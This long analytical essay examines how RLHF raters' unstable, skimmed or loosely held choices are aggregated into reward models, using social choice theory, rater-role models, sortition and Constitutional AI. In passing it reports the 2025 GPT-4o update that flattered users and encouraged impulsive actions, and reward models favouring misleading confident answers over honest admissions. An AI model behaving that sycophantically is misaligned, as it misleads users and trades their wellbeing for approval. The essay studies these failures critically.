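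The researchers measured consistency by grouping prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme with how widely they varied within random sets of that rater's scores. No rater scored the same prompt twice. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 counts as consistent, while one who gives 20 to a mild prompt and 90 to a serious one counts as inconsistent, though the second may have read more carefully.

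Raters who were more consistent tended to judge content as more harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this to suggest that unstable judgments lean permissive. It could also mean that stricter people judge by topic and more permissive people judge case by case. If so, the filter removes a moral outlook as well as noise.

For an aggregative democrat, excluding a non-attitude does not take away anyone's vote, because there was no preference to count. But someone has to decide which choices express real preferences, and Elster's imagined opponents feared that power. Some developers use it more directly, instead keeping raters who agree with the developer's own judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and similar traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistency would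 at least not single out an obvious demographic group.

### Judging the same pair again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of actual comparisons. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that the model wrote with access to stored facts about the participant and one that it wrote without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

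When raters judged the answers a second time, they preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had first marked "slightly better" (58.6%). Overall, they made the same choice 68% of the time. They were judging answers to their own questions, where it should be easiest to have a preference.

The 58.6% for slight preferences is further above chance than it looks, because participants could also answer "about the same", and the study counted a move to that option as a change. They chose it in about 18% of the judgments the researchers kept. Someone who chose it at that rate and otherwise picked at random would repeat a preference only about 41% of the time. But the 58.6% comes from only 29 cases. The 95% range is roughly 41% to 74% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones, and these ranges don't account for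 the same ten people having supplied all the cases. Strong preferences are probably steadier, but this study can't establish that.

Because of the retest, the researchers dropped slight preferences when building and testing their reward model. That reduces noise, but it also changes whose choices count. In the Pell Grant example, the 80% of customers who find the information mildly tedious would mark the answer without it "slightly better", while the students who need the grant would mark the answer with it "much better". Once the slight preferences are dropped, only the students' choices remain and the grant answer wins. A developer might welcome that result, but it comes from weighting people by how strongly they say they prefer an answer, which raters could learn to exaggerate.

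### Defending a choice nobody made

Psychologists can test how firmly people hold their choices by asking them to choose between two things, secretly swapping the result, and asking for their reasons. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of task that raters do.

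Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify choosing it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people objected to none.

One rater chose an answer that traced the link between Lucifer and the morning star to the planet Venus. On the next page, the same rater praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet.

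However, only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 69, about a third, drew on the answer the rater had really chosen, which suggests some memory of that choice. A further 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". So the 91% measures how often raters failed to object.

Ordinary RLHF records the rater's click and nobody swaps it afterwards, so the 91% is not a rate of wrong labels either. Wu notes that professional tools often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. The experiment shows that raters hold these choices loosely enough to defend the opposite one, which fits the idea that they form many of them on the spot.

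In a separate simulation of unstable labels, Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Accuracy on held-out comparisons changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the narrower score gap.

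The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If raters waver mainly on close calls, a given error rate would do more damage than it does in a simulation with random errors. But Wu did not measure which human choices waver, and the closeness of a pair here comes from a model's scores.

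### Answers that raters don't finish

A choice can also be unsettled because the rater has seen only part of what they are judging. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair. They blurred the text except where the reader pointed the mouse, so they could estimate which words each person had read.

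Readers rarely skipped words near the start of an answer and skipped more towards the end. In answers averaging 130 to 140 words, they skipped about 22 words in the one they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Some skipping is normal, since readers pass over words like "the", but the pattern suggests that people often made up their minds partway through. A warning or a serious mistake in the last paragraph would then influence the reward model less than the same words in the first.

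Agreement between raters would not reveal skimming. Pairs of raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%, a difference well within chance. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. They are probably right for many pairs of answers, because an answer can be plainly worse by its second sentence. But raters who all stop before an answer's problem appears will also agree about that answer.

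The method is slower and less natural than ordinary reading because raters must move a mouse to uncover the text. One reassuring result was that raters showed no bias towards whichever answer appeared first.

### What a choice is a preference for

Even if a rater reads everything and would make the same choice every day for a year, it isn't obvious what a developer can learn from that choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes elicited preferences, which are whatever an alignment method collects from people, from welfare preferences and all-things-considered preferences. Welfare preferences concern how outcomes affect a person's own life, setting other people aside. All-things-considered preferences concern what is best overall, including moral and social considerations. The same person can hold all of these at once, and they can conflict.

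Their example is a survey that asks people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Adding up the answers is a sensible way for the developer to learn what people would enjoy, but a poor guide to whether the chatbot should write such stories, because nobody asked the respondents to think about the writers. Respondents might well oppose it once they did.

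A rater's choice may not reflect what the rater wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF usually has raters judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and that this judgment need not express how they want the world to be. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters who share values may still disagree because they read a word like "helpful" differently.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against treating every change of mind as an error. A choice made after learning something has a better claim to represent a person than an earlier one. But preferences can also drift, or adapt to what is available, as with Elster's fox, and then neither the old nor the new one is obviously better informed. A retest can reveal a reversal but not which of these caused it.

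An update to ChatGPT showed publicly that what people approve of in the moment can differ from what is good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, a small-scale test on users had looked positive, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

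Users rated single answers instead of comparing them, and they chose whether to rate at all, so the Borda theorem doesn't describe how such data combine. The case is also weak evidence about how much damage the ratings did, because the update changed several other things, including how the model used memory, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But comparisons can also contribute to sycophancy. Wu cites a 2026 result by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia that RLHF can amplify it when raters' choices already favor sycophantic answers.

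### What averaging can and cannot remove

The natural reply to all this is that a reward model never relies on one choice. It pools thousands, and random errors in either direction cancel. The Borda theorem lets us say exactly when this works. Suppose raters reverse a share $s$ of their choices at random, at the same rate for every pair. The observed share who prefer $y$ to $w$ becomes $s + (1-2s)P(y \succ w)$, and averaging over opponents gives

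$$\mathrm{BC}'(y) = s + (1-2s)\,\mathrm{BC}(y).$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, this moves the Borda counts towards the middle but keeps their order. If the hundred raters from the earlier example reversed 20% of their choices, the average win rates of A, B and C would move from 0.55, 0.725 and 0.225 to 0.53, 0.635 and 0.335, and B would still come first. This also helps to explain why accuracy held up so well in Wu's simulation with random errors. Because the score gaps shrink, the same tuning pushes less strongly towards the winner, but the developer can compensate by raising $\beta$.

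The second part of the reply is that an unstable choice may reflect a weak preference rather than no preference. If someone picks A over B on three days out of four, it seems fair to record that they lean towards A, which is how the Bradley–Terry model was meant to work. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. The retest results are also compatible with it. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, two judgments match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Ignoring the "about the same" option, the 58.6% match rate for slight preferences implies that $p$ is about 0.71.

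The same 58.6% would appear if 17% of the choices were firm and the other 83% were coin tosses. Two judgments per person aren't enough to distinguish these populations. This may not affect the ranking, since coin tosses spread evenly over all pairs only narrow the gaps between counts further. But it matters a great deal for any claim that the model reflects what most raters prefer.

Random errors can change the ranking when they affect some pairs more than others. Suppose answers B and C differ only in the last paragraph, while A differs from both from the first line and wins 55% of its comparisons with each. All hundred raters would prefer B to C if they read to the end, but 80 of them stop early and choose between the two at random. B then wins 60% of its comparisons with C instead of all of them. Its average win rate falls from 0.725 to 0.525, below A's 0.55, so A gets the top score. No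 rater is biased against B, and adding more raters with the same reading habits would not change the result.

Averaging can cancel errors that go in different directions, but it can't remove an error that pushes most raters the same way. PluriHarms contains pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences almost cancelled out, with averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the change in wording shifted the average by about 15 points. Flattery and length can also push most raters the same way. When Wu reversed half the labels, which left no information in them, the smaller reward model still tended to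 score longer answers higher.

When only one rater judges each pair, errors can cancel out only across similar prompts, so if a prompt is unlike any other, nothing offsets a choice its rater might not have made on another day.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking raters' consistency by showing them about 5% of their items a second time, which would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Rewording some items would show whether phrasing affects raters' choices, and asking raters to reflect before choosing might help them settle views that are real but not yet firm. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would pass every consistency check. Detecting this requires asking raters what they thought the question meant, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend doing in interviews with 10 to 20 of them.

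## Are the raters voters, witnesses or stand-ins for the developer?

How a rater should interpret "helpful" depends on why the developer is asking. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. On the extension model, raters are stand-ins who apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. On the evidence model, they are witnesses who report a fact or a community's views. On the authority model, they are closer to voters. They decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because they represent the people the system will affect.

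### Three readings of a 60–40 split

If a hundred raters judge one pair of answers and sixty choose A, a reward model trained with the logistic loss fits a score gap of 0.41 whether the raters are voters, witnesses or stand-ins for the developer. What the developer should do with that gap depends heavily on which role the raters have.

If the raters are stand-ins for the developer and they disagree, some of them have misjudged what it wants. The developer can read the two answers and decide for itself, and if it prefers B, it can overrule the sixty raters who chose A.

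Now suppose the raters are witnesses to a fact, such as which of two medication doses is correct. Assume each rater picks the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others, and that A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is right by 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. A's net lead of twenty votes gives odds of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, so the developer should give A almost always. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent judges who are each right more often than not becomes more reliable as the group grows. At 60% reliability, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

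If the raters are voters, forty of them want B and nothing suggests they are mistaken. The choice between always giving A and giving B in four conversations out of ten is then a question of fairness.

Developers choose between these responses when they tune the model, without having to state the choice. If A and B were equally likely before tuning, ideal tuning gives A over B at odds of $1.5^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives A and B in proportion to the votes. With $\beta = 20$, it gives A at odds of 3,300 to 1, which is what a hundred such witnesses splitting 60 to 40 would justify. The score gap also doesn't depend on the number of raters. Six raters out of ten preferring A produce the same gap of 0.41 as sixty out of a hundred, although ten such witnesses would justify odds of only 2.25 to 1.

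### What each role requires

Coyne draws out what each model implies for recruiting raters, instructing them, checking them and combining their answers.

| | Stand-ins | Witnesses to a fact | Witnesses to community views | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People likely to judge as the developer would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample of the population |
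| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| How to check them | Compare them with the developer's own labels | See whether they agree with one another | Neither test fits | Neither test fits |
| How to combine them | One majority label is usually enough | One majority label may be enough | Keep the share on each side | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

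A developer is most likely to go wrong when checking the raters. Agreement is a good sign among witnesses to the same fact, but voters have no duty to agree, so a developer who removes dissenting voters is removing their votes.

Coyne thinks raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, a sort of "mini-legislature", and the developer consents to their authority. That consent is seldom explicit, though Coyne thinks the instructions can imply it. One objection is that raters answer to the company that hired them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies that can supervise the government itself, which shows that such an arrangement is possible. But the law usually protects members of such agencies when a minister dislikes their decisions, and raters have no comparable protection.

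Raters can fill some of these roles at the same time. People may have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random. But raters cannot be both stand-ins and voters, because choosing them for their agreement with the developer removes the independence that would give their votes authority.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022

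The raters who helped train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, were stand-ins for the developer, and OpenAI's researchers said so. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It says the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to any broader notion of human values. Coyne quotes a blunter passage from the same paper, "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers explain that they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne also reports that they screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

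Parts of the same project treated raters as witnesses to other people's wishes. The researchers asked them to infer what each prompt's writer had intended. They also looked for raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Coyne counts this as a minor case of "self-defeat", in which one feature of a pipeline works against another.

The researchers also changed the rating criteria. During training they gave priority to helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but in the final evaluations they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. It would be strange to ask voters to change their priorities in this way, though it is a normal request to make of employees.

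Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on which people they had hired. The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So raters from this pool were fairly interchangeable. These tests give little evidence about people outside the pool, and Ouyang and colleagues accept that they still need to study broader groups and questions on which people disagree.

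In the project that produced the HH-RLHF dataset, described in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They spot-checked the raters' writing instead of filtering raters by agreement, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. The raters' choices later matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time. Coyne classes these raters as witnesses.

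One result fits well with treating raters as witnesses. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the raters did. If raters are noisy witnesses to something the researchers can also see, pooling their judgments should cancel some of their errors and produce this pattern. However, the researchers suspected that the sample was poor, and their own judgments could be wrong.

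The raters were also unreliable witnesses on some points. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. In a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, but in its three most confident mistakes it preferred a sophisticated but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One of these answers gave the wrong number of electors in the American Electoral College. By the jury theorem, a majority is less reliable than a single rater when each rater is usually wrong. If confident prose misleads raters so often that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

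The harmlessness data, about 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, can hardly be votes. The researchers asked raters to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the *more* harmful of two replies. By choosing a reply, raters were identifying it as more harmful, not asking for more like it.

Coyne adds that Anthropic's researchers diluted the raters' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. This is thin evidence, because Bai and colleagues discuss the Slack channel mainly in connection with fair pay and reporting problems.

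Two of Coyne's other criticisms apply more widely. First, if instructions only ask for the more helpful answer, one rater may try to guess company policy, another may report what most people would think, and a third may say what they want. The reward model then learns from a mixture of answers to three questions. Second, a developer may claim to have deferred to the public while keeping control, shifting the blame for bad answers to the public. OpenAI avoided this in its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT by warning that the model might not match what people beyond its raters, researchers and customers wanted.

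Both papers describe methods from 2022, and either company may work differently now. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI used in its 2025 update to GPT-4o came from unscreened users. These users are good witnesses to whether an answer pleased them but poor witnesses to much else.

### How the pipeline compares with a vote

The 2022 pipelines followed the aggregative view in taking raters' choices as given, without asking for reasons. But the choices were often not the raters' own preferences, as the instructions about users' intentions and harmful replies show. Anthropic's raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference, which an election would have counted, and weighted the rest equally.

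The logistic loss ignores who supplied each label, so it meets May's condition of anonymity if each *label* is a voter. If each *person* is a voter, it violates that condition when some people supply more labels than others. In Anthropic's project, roughly 20 raters had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers drew up their list of preferred workers. If those 20 contributed equally, any 13 of them who agreed would have supplied more labels than everyone else combined.

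Suppose another 80 people supplied the remaining 20% of the labels, and on some question the prolific 20 prefer A while the other 80 prefer B. Four fifths of the labels then favour A, so the fitted gap is $\ln 4$, about 1.39, in favour of A, even though four fifths of the people reject it. OpenAI's loss partly corrects for this by dividing by the number of pairs in each ranking, apparently so that ranking nine answers counts no more than ranking four. But a rater who ranks more prompts still has more influence.

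An election also has a list of people entitled to vote, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI started with a population and chose raters to represent it. Anthropic recruited workers based in the United States from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, after spot-checks suggested that data from its general and international workers was considerably worse. OpenAI's data was over 96% English and came largely from prompts its customers had written. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, notes that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because labour there is cheap. Nobody chose these raters to represent the users, though they may judge answers as well as any other group would.

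Raters also cannot know what they are deciding. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that an election picks winners from a fixed list, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has yet written. A rater who prefers a cautious answer about lending money to a brother may also make the model more cautious about business loans, because the same network weights score both. A voter in a referendum can at least read the proposal, but even a fully briefed rater couldn't foresee this effect.

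The language model writes the options on the ballot, and at Anthropic earlier votes helped select them. For about 52,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, the language model usually drafted 16 replies, and a reward model trained on earlier comparisons picked high-scoring ones to show. Later raters were therefore less likely to see the kinds of answers that the first raters disliked. But Anthropic's raters also wrote their own questions and chose which reply the conversation would continue from, which gave them more say over the agenda than most voters have.

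Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think the agenda is set long before anyone compares two answers. By then, a small number of people have usually decided whether to build the system, what data to collect, which labels to use and what to optimise. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should have a say at each of these stages, and observe that the people with a stake in the labels typically don't supply them.

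Finally, Coyne mentions a common argument for accepting majority rule, that people vote on many issues and those who lose today may win another time. Raters hired for one project can't rely on a later vote, and pooled comparisons don't record who lost. OpenAI's raters could raise doubts with the researchers in the chat room, but the researchers made the final decisions.

### Drawing the raters by lot

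Existing data can close some of these gaps. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses sortition, the lottery method for choosing members of citizens' assemblies. The lottery picks a panel of raters that matches the US adult population, within a tolerance, on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. It also makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible.

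They tried two versions. One draws a single panel and trains only on its members' choices. The other keeps every rater but weights each by their chance of selection, $q_i$. If rater $i$ made $N_i$ comparisons, $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on the $j$th of them and the panel has $k$ places, the weighted loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}\right).$$

The bracket averages each person's comparisons, so doing more work no longer brings more influence. In the example with the 20 prolific raters and the 80 others, equal weight per person would turn a gap of 1.39 for A into the same gap for B. The factor $q_i$ corrects for who joined the pool. If a pool has 90 younger people and 10 older ones, and a panel of ten needs five of each, every younger person has a 5.6% chance of selection and every older person 50%. An older rater therefore counts nine times as much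 as a younger one. Weighting raters unequally in this way gives members of the population more equal treatment. This trade-off doesn't arise in May's theorem, where everyone votes.

The weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw, because rater $i$ sits on a share $q_i$ of them and has a weight of $1/k$ each time.

Sana and colleagues used PRISM, which records raters' demographic details, and tuned Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters with direct preference optimisation. To test the results, they took 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The tuned models finished in the same order at every size:

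| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 1st |
| PRISM's own subset representing the US | 230 | 9,541 | 2nd |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3rd |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4th |

At eight billion parameters, the panel's model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons and beat the model trained on PRISM's subset in 57.6%. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% (95% range 50.6% to 53.4%).

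Representativeness probably doesn't explain the panel's large lead over the weighted version, because the two have the same loss on average. Models trained on smaller datasets did better, and every model received the same number of updates, so training went through the panel's comparisons about twenty times and the full dataset twice. This repetition may explain some of the lead. Sana and colleagues partly addressed the concern by retraining the models on the two small datasets for fewer steps, so that their weights changed about as much as the others', and the order held. However, they drew only one panel for the main experiment, and resampling the test questions does not measure how much another panel would have changed the result. The comparison between the weighted and unweighted versions is a cleaner test of representativeness, and it shows a small effect.

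The choice of judge also matters, because GPT-5.2's judgments determined what counted as following a principle. The panel's location matters too. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, because PRISM had too few American raters to fill the quotas.

Sortition supplies two of the missing features, equal weight per person and a defined electorate. It does not change who writes the options or how choices are counted, since the same logistic loss combines the panel's choices. Panel members also learned nothing new about what they were deciding, because they had finished rating before the lottery selected them. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that "demographic representativeness is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy". In Coyne's terms, their panel is representative, but no developer has agreed to be bound by one.

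### Announcing the rule

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the counting rule openly. A developer would ask a jury, rather than one rater, to rank the answers to a prompt, apply a named voting rule to the jurors' rankings, and train the reward model on the resulting collective ranking. They call this reinforcement learning from collective human feedback.

For the hundred raters who split 55–45 between A and B, the developer would have to write down whether it uses majority rule, which picks A, or Borda, which picks B, and people could then object to that choice. The drawback is that fewer comparisons get rated, because a jury of five judging one comparison uses the budget for five comparisons judged by one rater each.

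In another version, the developer trains a model to predict how each type of rater would score an answer, simulates a representative population and combines the predicted scores with an explicit formula. This is cheaper, but no one in the simulated population has actually voted, so the result depends on accurate predictions even for groups with little data. Conitzer and colleagues also leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI, since a developer might give experienced raters more weight. That weighting makes sense if the raters are witnesses but is much harder to defend if they are voters.

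Dai and Fleisig agree that voting theory is useful but warn against copying its requirements unchanged. A rule that the answer most voters rank first must win has no clear meaning when the output is a set of scores with no single winner. Unanimity can carry over if it covers unseen answers. If everyone in the population values one answer above another by more than some margin, the first should outscore the second by more than that margin. Their version of the Condorcet condition is less convincing. It requires one answer to outscore another when the *average* valuation is higher by a margin, which they say captures majority preference. In the Pell Grant example, the average customer gains 1.2 from seeing the grant information while 80% would rather not see it, so their condition would give the higher score to the answer the minority prefers.

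Mishra argues from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique democratic way to align a model through RLHF, and that companies using different undisclosed rules could produce different models from identical preferences. The conclusion is right but applies equally to parliaments. Several voting rules treat raters equally, and under Arrow's theorem a developer still has to choose among them. This is a good argument for Mishra's proposal that companies publish the voting rule in a model's documentation. Mishra noted in 2023 that developers such as OpenAI did not report it.

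Mishra's second argument uses the economist Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights. If a choice is someone's own business, such as the colour of their walls, society should let them make it. Sen proved that no rule can always give even two people this kind of control while also respecting unanimous preferences. Mishra's example has two raters and three possible statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't, and (3) its agenda is complicated. One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. These rankings don't produce a contradiction, because statement 2 could win without overriding any preference the raters share.

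Sen's pattern appears if the first rater ranks three options 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 1, 2, 3. If the first rater decides between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3, the first rules out 1 and the second rules out 3. Only 2 is left, but both raters prefer 1 to 2.

But a chatbot's verdict on a party hardly seems to be either rater's private business. The theorem fits better when the question is what an assistant says to each user in their own conversations. A developer can then often respect everyone's wishes by giving different users different answers, which is close to Mishra's recommendation of models aligned to particular groups. The conflict returns when raters have "nosy" preferences about what other people hear. Mishra goes too far in concluding that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. Sen's theorem shows only that no rule can meet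 its conditions for some sets of preferences, and actual users may not have such preferences.

### Can raters' choices make a contested answer legitimate?

Coyne recommends that developers split rating into separate questions, each with its own pipeline, instead of giving raters a single role. A company may decide its chatbot's tone for itself, so on that question raters can stand in for the developer. Judging whether a medication dose is right calls for knowledgeable witnesses, and judging whether a song lyric is offensive calls for witnesses to community standards. Coyne reserves voters for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public is owed a say in whether the chatbot should decline. Someone must still decide how much each pipeline counts when they conflict,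 and Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, belongs to stand-ins, witnesses or voters.

Other philosophers doubt that raters could ever act as voters. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), argue that neither crowdsourced judgments nor RLHF gives people good reason to accept a model's morally controversial answers, either as evidence of what is right or as a political decision. Their case against treating the answers as evidence looks strong, because nobody can show that each rater is right more often than not on a contested moral question, and without that the jury theorem doesn't support the majority view.

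The political argument is easier to challenge. A representative panel whose decisions the developer had promised to follow would have more legitimacy than 40 contractors. But Coyne concedes that the public never consented to such a panel or elected it, so its legitimacy would depend entirely on its members having been chosen by lottery.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues that having more people take part in more decisions about AI takes a lot of resources, overlaps with institutions that already govern on the public's behalf, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. For chatbots, that would mean relying more on accountable regulators and less on larger pools of raters. But regulators seldom decide how a chatbot should answer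 a question about abortion, and many people wouldn't want them to.

For now the developer makes that decision, and Coyne sees one advantage in saying so. If raters are openly stand-ins, the company remains responsible for what its model tells people, whereas if they are witnesses or voters, it can say it had good reason not to interfere.

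## What changes when written principles guide the feedback?

A developer that accepts responsibility for its model's answers can also write down the standard it wants them to meet. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant using a constitution, or list of written principles, instead of asking raters which answers were harmful. They chose the word "constitution" partly to point out that every developer trains its models on some set of principles, even if nobody has stated them.

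### From a principle to a score

The first of the method's two stages began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which therefore tended to comply with harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. After each reply, they gave the assistant one written instruction to criticise the reply, for example by identifying anything illegal or racist, and another to rewrite it accordingly. They did this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies.

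In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, compared the replies under a written principle. Its probabilities became the training targets, so a target could be "70% for A" rather than just "A". The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage and drew one at random for each comparison. One of them asked for the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

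"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" trained one reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which a language model had judged using written principles, and 135,296 comparisons in which human raters had picked the more helpful answer. About 43% of the data therefore still consisted of human choices, which determined what counted as helpful, while the principles guided only the judgments of harm.

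Human judges found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Some of that advantage may come from a change of criterion. The researchers told the judges to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The raters who supplied the other assistant's training data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. But written principles also make the criterion easier to change, because researchers can edit a sentence instead of paying for new labels. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and thought the assistant's behaviour improved.

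### Sixteen principles as sixteen voters

Bai and colleagues write that once the feedback model has supplied its labels, the remaining training is "exactly the same as RLHF". It seems to follow, though they do not say so, that the reward model never learns which principle lay behind a label. That would make the principle hidden context, and the Borda theorem would apply with principles in place of raters. This is an inference from the published procedure, and nobody has tested it on Anthropic's models.

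Under the theorem's idealised conditions, and looking only at the machine-labelled comparisons, the fitted scores would rank answers by

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16} p_c(y \succ w),$$

where $p_c(y \succ w)$ is the probability that the feedback model gives to $y$ over $w$ when its prompt contains principle $c$. The proof carries over because the logistic loss depends only on the average target for each pair.

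Suppose somebody asks how to get into a locked phone. Reply A declines in one line; B declines, explains why and suggests asking the manufacturer; and C describes a method. Of the constitution's sixteen principles, nine concern safety and rank the replies A, B, C, and seven concern courtesy and rank them B, C, A. If the feedback model is always certain, A wins 56% of its comparisons on average, B wins 72% and C wins 22%. B gets the highest score, although most of the principles put A first and a reader who counted them would have predicted A.

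Repeating an idea across principles also gives it more weight, whether or not the drafters intended that. Bai and colleagues say that many of their principles are quite similar and address harm in a general way. An idea that appears in six of the sixteen principles guides six labels in sixteen.

The fractional labels make a principle's influence depend on the feedback model's confidence. In the Pell Grant example, suppose one principle in sixteen asks for the reply that best serves people with little money. The feedback model gives the answer with the grant information 99% under that principle and 47% under each of the other fifteen. The average is just over 50%, so the grant answer narrowly wins. If the feedback model had to make a plain choice each time, the grant answer would win only one comparison in sixteen. The low-income students could not get the same result by clicking, because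 a click doesn't record how strong a preference is. However, the feedback model's confidence shows how clearly a principle favours one answer, which may have little to do with how much anyone has at stake.

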